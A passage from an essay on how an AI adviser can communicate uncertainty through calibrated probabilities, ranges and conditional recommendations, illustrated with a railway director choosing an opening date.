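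But people can check numbers over time, which they can't do with "possible". If an AI gives each of 20 events a 35 per cent chance, about seven should happen. If 14 do, its users know that its estimates in such cases are too low. Such a check is little help with a single rail opening, so an AI that can't justify a precise figure should give a range and say whether its recommendation holds across all of it. With a threshold of 75 per cent, June is the better choice whether the chance of finishing the tests is 25 or 45 per cent. If the AI has no basis for even a range, it should say so and tell the director to ask the engineers.

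An AI may have good reason not to recommend anything when a decision depends on contested values. Better forecasts can't settle whether to legalise euthanasia, for example, and a model that pressed its own answer on millions of people could have an undue influence. The participants in Stray and colleagues' study also generally approved of balanced answers. But the AI can say outright "I'm not recommending either option" and name the value the choice depends on, so that neither side can claim its support.

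The AI can also make a conditional recommendation. It may not know how much the railway's passengers would mind a delay, or how badly a missed date would damage the railway's reputation. Given a 35 per cent chance that the tests will be finished in time, it could say that announcing March makes sense only if missing the date would cost less than about half as much as a needless delay. The director and the head of operations could still disagree about those costs, but neither could claim that the AI had settled the matter.
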